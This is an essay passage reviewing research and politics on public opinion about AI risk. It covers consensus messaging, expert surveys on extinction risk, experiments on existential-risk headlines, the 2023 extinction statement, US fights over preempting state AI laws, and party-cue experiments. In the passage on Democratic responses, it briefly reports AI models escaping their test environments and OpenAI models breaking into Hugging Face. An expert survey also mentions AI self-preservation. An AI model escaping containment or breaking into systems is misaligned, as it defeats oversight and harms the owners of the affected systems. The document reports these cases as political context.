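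Researchers disagree about how much telling people about a scientific consensus achieves. Supporters of the "gateway belief" model argue that people who learn that scientists agree become more certain and more worried, which then increases their support for action. In *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017), Dan Kahan reanalyzed the data from a prominent study behind the model and rejected the study's conclusions. He also cited experiments by other researchers who found no effect on beliefs or on support for climate policies, including one in which the consensus message backfired among politically sophisticated Republicans. The model's supporters replied that he had left out most of the studies with positive results.

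The 27-country experiment supports part of each case. Consensus messages do change beliefs, as the model's supporters say, but one message changes them very little, and a small change in belief falls well short of support for a policy. There was also no sign that the messages divide people politically. They corrected misperceptions more among right-leaning people and those with little trust in climate scientists, who had more to correct. The participants were online volunteers, and 68% had university degrees, so the exact figures may not hold for whole populations.

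Anyone hoping to use this method on AI risk needs a consensus to report.

### How far AI researchers disagree

The public mostly hears from the extremes. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who puts it at effectively zero. An existential catastrophe is one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

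Field surveyed 111 experts, about two-thirds of them academics, to find out why they disagree. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to believe that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

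Many experts did not fit neatly into two opposing camps. Of the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a danger can deserve attention and still be exaggerated.

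Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. For example, 63% of the experts had never heard of, or had only heard of, "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about catastrophe have more reason to read about it. Field also had participants read short passages, some by writers warning about AI or other technologies, and their views barely changed.

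In a much larger survey, 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report 4,260 responses that their team at University College London (UCL) collected in June and July 2024. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the answers into about 50 categories. Malicious use was the most common answer at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Because the question asked for only one worry, the 3% leaves out researchers who worry about extinction but worry more about something else.

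In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, writes that this figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group (4%) worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values. Combining that group with existential risk gives up to 7%, about the same as jobs. But combining categories also strengthens the other side, because nearly 25% of answers mentioned some kind of misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

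The question itself has a bigger effect. A researcher who thinks misuse is certain and gives extinction a 5% chance could easily name misuse as the greatest worry. In 2023, the research organization AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half answered 5% or more.

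| Question to AI researchers | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is extinction or a similar loss of power? | Half said 5% or more | Scientific American |
| Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed | Field |
| Are catastrophic risks generally overstated? | 43% agreed | Field |
| Do AI's risks outweigh its benefits? | 9% said yes | O’Donovan and colleagues |
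| What one thing worries you most? | 3% named existential risk | O’Donovan and colleagues |

Someone could take one row of this table and report that AI researchers fear extinction, or take another and report that they don't.

Critics of the AI Impacts survey argue that its questions encourage alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because many of the questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task, which not all researchers expect. Tim van Erven, who took part and regretted it, objected that the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking researchers for a probability implies that they have special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain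 they are.

Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey, replied that it is important to know whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. Her point is reasonable, because the UCL question doesn't measure how many researchers consider extinction a real possibility. But Dietterich is right that most respondents probably did no careful risk analysis. The 5% figure is better read as a sign that many researchers won't rule out extinction than as a measurement of the danger.

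None of these surveys used a representative sample. Response rates were about 14% for AI Impacts, 10% for Field and 8% for UCL. People with strong views may have been more likely to answer, and some skeptics, such as Dietterich, refused to take part. The AI Impacts and UCL answers date from 2023 and 2024, and Field warns that progress in AI can make such results out of date within a few years.

Still, the surveys show that experts disagree about AI catastrophe, and their opinions look more like economists' divided views on the minimum wage than their closer agreement on a carbon tax. If Koehler's results carry over, a television debate between Yampolskiy and LeCun would not make experts seem much more divided than they are, but it would leave out the many researchers in between. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits,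 about twice the share among the public.

### Do warnings of extinction hide present harms?

Some of the fiercest disagreement is between people who all want AI companies to be more careful. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. Other researchers objected that the letter dwelt on speculative dangers and ignored harms that AI was already causing. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes the popular picture of these two camps, which it calls Ethics and Alignment. The Ethics camp supposedly cares about bias, inequality and mistreated workers, and the Alignment camp about losing control of AI.

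The Ethics camp mainly objects that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. A *Nature* editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics add that the distraction suits AI companies, which would rather discuss a hypothetical disaster than the harm their products do now. The Alignment camp replies that dealing only with present harms could be futile if AI later causes a catastrophe. Bristow and colleagues think this division is too simple, since many people fit neither camp and the two camps support many of the same policies.

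Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge that talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, each with different participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The samples were balanced for ideology and gender.

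They randomly divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in topic but not in style.

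Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read the existential headlines should rate these harms as less serious than the control group does. The table shows the difference from the control group in points on each scale.

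| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The asterisks mark differences that could be due to chance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and you would expect three or four of those to pass the usual 5% test by luck alone.

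The headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause an existential catastrophe, without consistently making them less concerned about immediate harms. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. The only result that fits the claim that talk of existential risk distracts people from immediate harms is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance. It was probably a fluke, because it did not reappear when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with more people in June.

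This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people dismiss bias or job losses. But critics in the Ethics camp worry at least as much about regulators, academics and funders, and an experiment on the public cannot show what those groups neglect. People can rate every risk highly, but legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money, so both must choose which risks to address. The experiment also cannot show the effect of years of coverage from a single reading.

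The experiment also tested warnings that nobody contradicted. In real life, the same person may read that AI could end humanity and then read that this is hype, and the contradiction could produce the doubt that Aklin and Urpelainen found.

### The 2023 extinction statement

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement, published by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. This was an unusually clear expert cue. The signers included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and the sentence was short enough for a headline. It also proposed no policy that a party could oppose, unlike the company leaders' appeal of September 2026.

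In a survey soon afterwards, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Many of those who agreed may have found the idea sensible anyway, so the result doesn't mean the signers persuaded them.

The same researchers later asked a new group of people to explain their answers. This time 31% disagreed, and the reasons they gave included:

- other problems are more important (36%)
- AI will not cause extinction (23%)
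- AI is not a threat yet (22%)
- people will keep AI under control (9%)

Many of those who put other problems first were objecting to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, so they might still have supported some action on AI. Others named climate change, which the statement had left out. Among people who disagreed with the statement, 43% of those below the median age said other problems mattered more, compared with 28% of those above it. But people's stated reasons are not always their real ones, and the researchers had not planned the age comparison in advance.

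Some readers of the survey thought that leaving out climate change made the statement seem right-wing. Others replied that including it would have put off conservatives, and perhaps also people on the left who would think the mention belittled climate change. Nobody had tested either idea, but the exchange shows how people can read a political meaning into an expert statement that mentions no party.

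People can also agree with a statement without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that the extinction statement and similar warnings got attention but failed to mobilize the public. They work for advocacy and communications organizations and want more public pressure for AI regulation. Their evidence is that few people searched online for "AI extinction" even after the statement, and that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news spread of suicides linked to chatbots. They think the warnings failed because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to a disaster unlike anything they have experienced.

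A survey in October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages in each. Messages about jobs did best, closely followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

The claim that the warnings failed to mobilize people is plausible. As late as mid-2026, few voters in Jain's poll counted AI among their top issues. But we can't tell from search figures what would have happened without the statement, and the message test only ranks messages against one another, so even the last-placed message may have persuaded people. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about existential risk raised belief in the danger compared with no headlines, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply shut out reminders of death. The warnings may have convinced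 some people that AI is dangerous without giving them a reason to act.

In the same test, messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, whereas messages about existential risk did poorly in nearly every group that Trippenbach and colleagues examined. The weak appeal of extinction messages in late 2025 therefore does not seem to have depended on party.

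## Who disagrees about AI in American politics

Voters can follow their party on AI only if the party has a position, and by August 2026 neither party had one on most AI questions. The biggest national dispute was over preemption, a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. It set President Trump and large technology companies against many Republican governors and several Republican senators, and in 2026 it also divided Democrats. The parties took opposing positions on some narrower questions, especially racial bias in AI systems.

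### Four ways an AI bill becomes partisan

Congress had passed no general AI law by August 2026, so the states have the longest record on AI legislation. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied that record from 2019 to 2022, before ChatGPT made AI widely discussed. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states completed their survey.

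| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | +6 |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% | +9 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% | −3 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: automating jobs | 30% | 18% | +12 |
| Prefer formal regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% | +29 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: police use | 51% | 18% | +33 |
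| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | +36 |

Only about 43 of the respondents were Democrats and 84 were Republicans. Even in a random sample, groups that small would give each gap a margin of error of up to 18 points. The last three gaps are well above that. The first four may not exist, though the true gap on ethical risks could also be as large as 20 points. The survey is therefore better evidence of party disagreement about police, weapons and formal regulation than of agreement on the other questions. The 2% response rate is another reason for caution.

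Jacobson and her colleagues looked at four state debates to find out what turns a shared worry into a partisan dispute. They identified four triggers: how legislators define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the bill is attached to.

Idaho shows the effect of defining the problem differently. In 2019 its legislature considered a bill on software that helps judges decide which defendants to release before trial. The bill originally required proof that such software was free of bias, and supporters warned of racial discrimination. Opponents denied that the bias existed. The Republican sponsor then argued that the real problem was secrecy, because nobody outside the company could see how the software weighed each factor. He dropped the bias requirement and kept one that opened the software's documentation to public inspection.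 The overwhelmingly Republican legislature passed the bill unanimously.

In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that required employers who use AI to review video interviews to notify applicants and get their consent. Two years later, an amendment required employers who relied only on AI to choose whom to interview to report the race and ethnicity of their applicants and hires to the state. A small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against the amendment, although it included no penalties and a Republican representative defended it as a modest first step.

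Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed Colorado's 2021 bill on insurance pricing or asked for radical changes to it, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. In the survey, Republican legislators had ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as sources to listen to on AI, but the two parties were about equally willing to consult academics on specific AI questions.

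The next year, Colorado restricted facial recognition, and some Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for this one. Jacobson and colleagues think it helped that the bill covered schools as well as the police, because the parties already had fixed positions on policing. They use the term "subsystem shopping" for when a bill's supporters look for the policy area where they will meet the least resistance.

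The four triggers are a sensible list, but four cases cannot show how much each one matters. The Illinois amendment introduced both a new tool and the subject of race. Six academics testified for Colorado's facial recognition bill and only two witnesses testified against it, so the witnesses may have mattered more than the schools. The study also covers only bills that became law, which leaves out any that party conflict blocked. None of the four cases was about AI causing a catastrophe.

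Some of the agreement was also shallow. Republicans may have accepted notification rules to head off stricter ones, while Democrats accepted them as a start. Both could vote yes in 2019 and still disagree as soon as someone proposed stricter rules.

### Did officials drift apart?

In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) analyzed 32 state roll-call votes on AI between 2019 and 2022. Some of the bills protected consumers, for example from discrimination or misuse of AI, and the rest were mostly about economic growth. They estimated that a Democrat had a 99.8% chance of voting for a consumer protection bill and a Republican had an 84% chance. Party made no clear difference to votes on the other bills.

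An 84% chance of support indicates little party opposition, but the figures probably understate disagreement because legislative leaders seldom hold a final vote on a bill they expect to lose. Early AI votes divided the parties less than votes on other subjects did, but by 2022 the average AI vote divided them more. There were so few AI votes that a handful of contentious bills could account for the change, which Parinandi and colleagues do not claim to explain. They also found that states where Trump had won a larger share of the vote introduced fewer AI bills, but full Democratic control of a state's government made no clear difference to the number introduced.

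Local officials also differed by party. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, before and after the surge in attention to AI that followed ChatGPT's release. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats of many specific policies, including bias audits for hiring software, rules on AI in sentencing and parole, and taxes on companies that use robots. Neither officials' expectations about AI's effects nor the partisan gap in those expectations differed significantly between the two years.

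Officials of both parties could want some regulation and still disagree about what it should do. Of the state legislators Jacobson and colleagues surveyed, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Republicans could answer such a general question with a rule they would like in mind, but a roll call on insurance pricing is a vote on a specific rule.

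The public heard hardly any of these state debates. Few people know how their state representative voted on facial recognition, let alone who testified. The debates are useful as early signs of where the parties might divide, but voters were far more likely to hear a cue from the president.

### The fight over state laws

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's "big, beautiful" budget bill. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) lists Microsoft, Meta and the White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks among its supporters. The opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. There were 27 Republican governors at the time, so nearly two-thirds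 of them opposed a measure that White House advisers supported.

Some Republicans in Congress opposed the moratorium on state AI regulations because of concerns about deepfakes (realistic fake videos of real people), lost jobs and states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, then one of Trump's best-known allies, threatened to vote against the budget bill unless the Senate removed the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried that it would block state laws protecting children and privacy. She negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, that would have shortened it to five years and exempted some state laws. After the deal collapsed, Blackburn joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove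 the moratorium, and the Senate voted 99–1 to do so on July 1, 2025.

Senators agreed less about whether states should regulate AI than the vote suggests. Cruz was one of the 99 who voted against the moratorium, because by then it was clearly going to lose and voting for it would have gained nothing. Cantwell, on the winning side, also wanted a national AI framework, and IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* quotes her saying that the vote gave the Senate time to write one. The vote is good evidence that no party line existed on this moratorium, but much weaker evidence about views on preemption in general. Later that year, Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, but it failed there as well.

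Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. A president can't repeal state laws by order, so he relied on lawsuits and federal funding. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband funding. He also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centers and the states' own use of AI.

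The order did not stop states from trying to regulate AI. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that, as of June, the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money, and state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than the year before. Illinois legislators almost unanimously passed a bill requiring developers of the most advanced models to adopt plans for preventing catastrophes and have outside auditors check that they follow them. Republicans who voted for the bill were going against a public order from Trump on a measure that deals directly with catastrophic risk.

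Also in June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft House bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. This time the loudest objections came from Trahan's own party. A commission of House Democrats said the draft did not "meet the enormity of the moment", according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The House Republican leader, Steve Scalise, supported preemption but said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee and its chairman, Brett Guthrie, for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte. In September, Senate negotiators were considering overriding state AI laws in exchange for a legal duty of care for companies and federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

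### What each side argues

Supporters of preemption say that fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow, particularly for start-ups that can't afford the lawyers. They add that a state's law can reach beyond its borders. If California tells a company how to test a model, the company will probably test it that way for customers in Texas too, although Texans had no vote on the rule. Trump's order also argued that the United States is in a race for AI supremacy and that state rules would slow it down. It objected on ideological grounds to a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, saying that such laws might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on different groups.

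Opponents reply that there is no national standard to replace the state laws. If Congress blocks the states first and then fails to agree on anything, companies will face almost no AI-specific rules. Cantwell called even the softened moratorium a giveaway to technology companies because it would also shield them from lawsuits. Conservative opponents add that Republicans usually defend the right of states to govern themselves. Some safety advocates also worry that a weak federal law could be worse than none if it cancels stronger state laws.

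The patchwork argument is strongest for rules on how companies build and test large models, because a company normally trains one model for the whole country. It is much weaker for rules on whether a school in Denver may use facial recognition. The best argument against preemption depends on Congress doing nothing, so it is much weaker if preemption comes with a strict federal law. Many people on both sides could probably accept some version of that compromise. They disagree about how strict the federal law should be and whether to trust Congress to pass it, and neither question has an obvious Republican or Democratic answer.

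Campaign groups have taken up the same argument. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls for one national framework instead of differing state laws. Public First, a rival group that has received money from Anthropic, favors safeguards for advanced AI and opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal standard. Both groups support Republicans and Democrats, so voters can learn little from their advertising about which position is the Republican one. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which focuses on AI safety, opposed the preemption of state laws in the Obernolte–Trahan draft, as did the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American labor unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union.

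### Republicans against Republicans

Two conservatives, Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis, are among the best-known Republican opponents of Trump's approach to AI. Hawley, a senator from Missouri, is usually a staunch Trump ally. He wrote an AI bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and by September 2026 the two were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on it, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), relaying a Politico report, said his "populist push" against AI exposed a split with the president. DeSantis, the governor of Florida, proposed state AI protections in December 2025 and argued that an executive order could not override state legislation.

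Populist conservatives distrust large technology companies and worry about what chatbots do to children and what automation does to workers. These objections have little in common with the old Republican case for deregulation. They make populist conservatives possible allies for Democrats, but only on some subjects, since a conservative who wants to protect children from chatbots may still oppose a law on algorithmic discrimination.

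Republican officials could oppose Trump on AI without persuading most of his voters. In the 2020 experiment on an invented bill, Republicans followed Trump just as much after reading that their party's members in Congress disagreed with him. But applying that result to AI assumes people have heard a clear position from Trump, and by August 2026 his record was hard to summarize.

Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order in January 2025. The next month, his vice president, JD Vance, told an international summit in Paris that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. In 2026 the administration became more willing to intervene. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review, and that his administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw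 its newest models from public use. The administration lifted those controls about a month later. By August it had completed a secret framework under which companies would give the government up to 30 days to review models before releasing them. The framework was voluntary and covered only closed models with advanced hacking abilities.

Trump also said in June that he would discuss government stakes in AI companies, so that the American public "essentially becomes a partner". Days earlier, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, had announced a plan for the government to take half of each major AI firm. Sanders wanted votes on company boards and the power to block harmful decisions, while Trump talked mainly about sharing the money. Still, a Republican who heard both men would not have learned from them to see government ownership as a left-wing idea.

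Trump was mostly consistent. He opposed mandatory rules, especially state ones, and wanted the United States to win a technological race. A voter who paid close attention could have worked that out, but one who saw only the headlines might have read that he was freeing AI companies from regulation in December and taking their models offline in June.

### Democrats against Democrats

Democrats generally favor more regulation than Republicans do, but they have disagreed about how much. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a major safety bill that California's Democratic legislature had passed. Trahan thought a bipartisan deal was worth three years of preemption, while the Democrats on the House commission did not. Ted Lieu, one of the commission's leaders, said it did not speak for the party. He expected it to have a framework ready by the end of the year in case Democrats won a majority,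 so in mid-2026 the party was still working out its position.

Sanders went furthest, urging the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in August 2026 to pause AI development. He cited models that had escaped their test environments and the use of AI to design viruses. *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder request from Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats, who cited the same kind of escape, as well as lost jobs, and asked for public hearings with the companies' chief executives. Some Republicans were equally alarmed. Alabama's Republican attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI after its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and he and 14 other attorneys general asked the company to halt similar tests.

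### Which questions had a party cue by August 2026

A cue is clear here if the two parties' leading figures have publicly taken opposite sides, with few prominent exceptions. Cues are clearest on racial bias. State legislators were already divided over it in 2021, Trump attacked Colorado's law in his order, and in August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, following another of his orders, announced that it would no longer pursue discrimination claims based only on unequal outcomes. The subject was partisan long before AI, as Jacobson and colleagues would expect.

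| Question | Party cue by August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Should the law target unequal racial outcomes from AI? | Clear: Democrats mostly for, Trump and most Republicans against |
| Should federal law override state AI laws? | Clear from Trump, but not from Republicans as a whole; most Democrats who spoke out were against |
| Should AI rules be as light as possible? | Clear from Trump; Republican populists disagreed, and Democrats differed over how strict to be |
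| Should developers have to guard against catastrophes? | Not clear: Trump preferred voluntary review, but Republicans in Illinois voted for a mandatory law |
| Should the law protect children from chatbots? | No divide: leaders of both parties said yes |
| Is AI a threat to jobs? | Not clear: Sanders and some Republican populists both said so |
| Should the public own part of AI companies? | Not clear: Trump and Sanders were both interested |
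| Should companies pause or slow development? | Not clear: Sanders wanted a pause, but the slowdown dispute had not yet begun |
| Could AI cause human extinction? | None: neither party had taken a position |

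## Experiments that attach a source or a party to a view on AI

Researchers have hardly begun to test whether party cues change people's minds about AI. No published experiment seems to have attached Trump's name, or either party's, to a position on AI risk. The closest test is a pair of June 2026 poll questions about a Bernie Sanders bill. Other experiments have varied the speaker without mentioning a party, or have compared messages with no speaker attached.

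In an early study, *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) randomly varied the content and source of media messages about AI in a representative US survey. The messages covered racial bias in automated decisions, job automation and the social effects of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. None covered catastrophic risk, and the study's abstract gives no results.

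### One bill, with and without Bernie Sanders

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 American adults about Sanders's proposal to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund. A randomly chosen 841 read that Sanders had proposed the legislation, while the other 849 read only that "a Senator" had. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) adds the results for Republicans.

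| Answer | "A Senator" | Sanders named | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults: support | 69% | 64% | −5 |
| All adults: strongly support | 21% | 24% | +3 |
| All adults: strongly oppose | 12% | 15% | +3 |
| Republicans: support | 59% | 48% | −11 |

The 5-point drop among all adults is about the size of its margin of error. The drop among Republicans is more convincing. Without Sanders's name, 82% of Democrats and 77% of independents supported the bill. Overall support would be 69% only if Republicans were about half the sample, or roughly 400 Republicans in each group. At that sample size, the margin of error on the Republican drop is about 8 points.

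Republicans made up half the sample, so the 11-point fall in their support lowers total support by 5 or 6 points, which accounts for the whole drop. Combined support among Democrats and independents therefore seems to have barely changed. If Democrats stayed at 82%, naming Sanders widened the partisan gap from 23 points to 34. That would fit Nicholson's finding that an endorsement can put off opponents without winning over supporters. Another possible explanation is that support among Democrats, already at 82%, had little room to rise.

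Sanders's name also seemed to lower support for the bill among adults under 30, from 81% to 69%. This is odd because he is known for his young following, and with four age groups to compare, it may be due to chance.

The poll is good evidence that attaching a politician's name to an AI policy can change Republicans' views of it, but it is only one poll about one unusual politician. As an independent, Sanders gives a less clear party cue than a Democratic leader would. Republicans may also have reacted to his reputation on public ownership of companies, which people were arguing about long before AI. The question didn't mention any danger from AI.

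Some other studies include party cues but lack a comparison that would isolate their effect. The advocacy group Demand Progress (2025) told 747 Democrats that Trump and some Republicans in Congress were the main backers of a bill to stop states from regulating AI. About 70% wanted Democratic leaders to oppose the bill. Nobody answered the same question without Trump's name, so we can't tell how much of the opposition was a reaction to him.

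*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that Democrats in the United States and Green Party supporters in Germany were more likely than other parties' supporters to want AI systems moderated, for example to make them safer or less biased. The researchers think party leaders helped shape these views, because the pattern matches what the leaders say. The pattern could equally have arisen because people who want moderation tend to support those parties.

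Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, randomized a party's name. They told some people about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republican candidates. They later asked whether regulation should focus on safety or innovation, and whether to stop the development and use of powerful AI immediately. This treatment links a party to misconduct with AI but gives no information about the party's position on AI. Among 1,477 people who rated Republicans far above Democrats, 41% agreed that powerful AI should be stopped for the time being, though some of them had presumably just read about AI deception.

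### Speakers without a party

In experiments that don't mention parties, what a text says about AI affects people's views more than who says it. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) used a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Participants read a text from either a scientist or a news outlet, which said either that AI can save energy or that it consumes a great deal. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group's average was 8.5, and the table shows how much each text raised or lowered ratings relative to that average.

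| Text | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The negative texts also lowered people's expectations of what AI will do for humanity by 10.5 points on a similar scale, although the texts discussed only energy and emissions. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies rose by 5.4 points.

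The messenger clearly affected only one of the many outcomes, whether people preferred an AI-enabled refrigerator. With that many comparisons, chance alone would produce about one such result. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so everyone who read a text was hearing from scientists, and no one saw the two messengers disagree. So we can infer little from this result about what would happen if the speakers were Trump and a Democratic governor.

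For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Most read a statement about AI, automation and the economy by a fictitious politician with no party. In the optimistic version, the politician promised to promote the technology; in the pessimistic version, to protect workers from it; and in the balanced version, to do both. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, so nearly everyone received the message in Zaller's sense.

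| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | no clear change |

The effects did not differ significantly by country or political ideology. People whose earlier views the statement contradicted generally moved most on policy. For example, the optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who started out pessimistic. Under Zaller's model, people should behave this way when they can't tell which side a message comes from.

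Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI discourages people from taking political action and reduces polarization. They use "politicizing" to mean that a politician talks about the subject, without any parties taking sides, and "polarization" to mean that people choose the optimistic or pessimistic petition instead of the balanced one, whatever their party. Each participant read only one statement, so the experiment didn't reproduce a public dispute. It gives better evidence that a politician can talk about AI without automatically dividing left from right than it does about the effects of such a dispute.

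The effects on policy views may not have lasted. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no differences between the groups. But with around 750 people in each group, they could easily have missed a remaining effect of 3 or 4 points. Survey answers also overstated how many people would act, since nearly 43% of all participants said they would sign one of the petitions but only about 3% went to the website and did so.

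The most obvious gap in these experiments is that none of them tests statements from company leaders. In Verasight's June poll, 43% of adults thought that AI companies propose regulation mainly to benefit themselves, 9% thought they do it mainly to protect the public, and a third weren't sure. People might therefore find a warning less convincing if it came from an AI company and more convincing if it came from a scientist, but testing this would require a randomized experiment that compares the two.

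### Telling people that a chatbot is biased against them

Trump has often called AI "woke", meaning that it favors progressive views, and in July 2025 he signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how this kind of accusation affects a chatbot's ability to change people's minds about economics.

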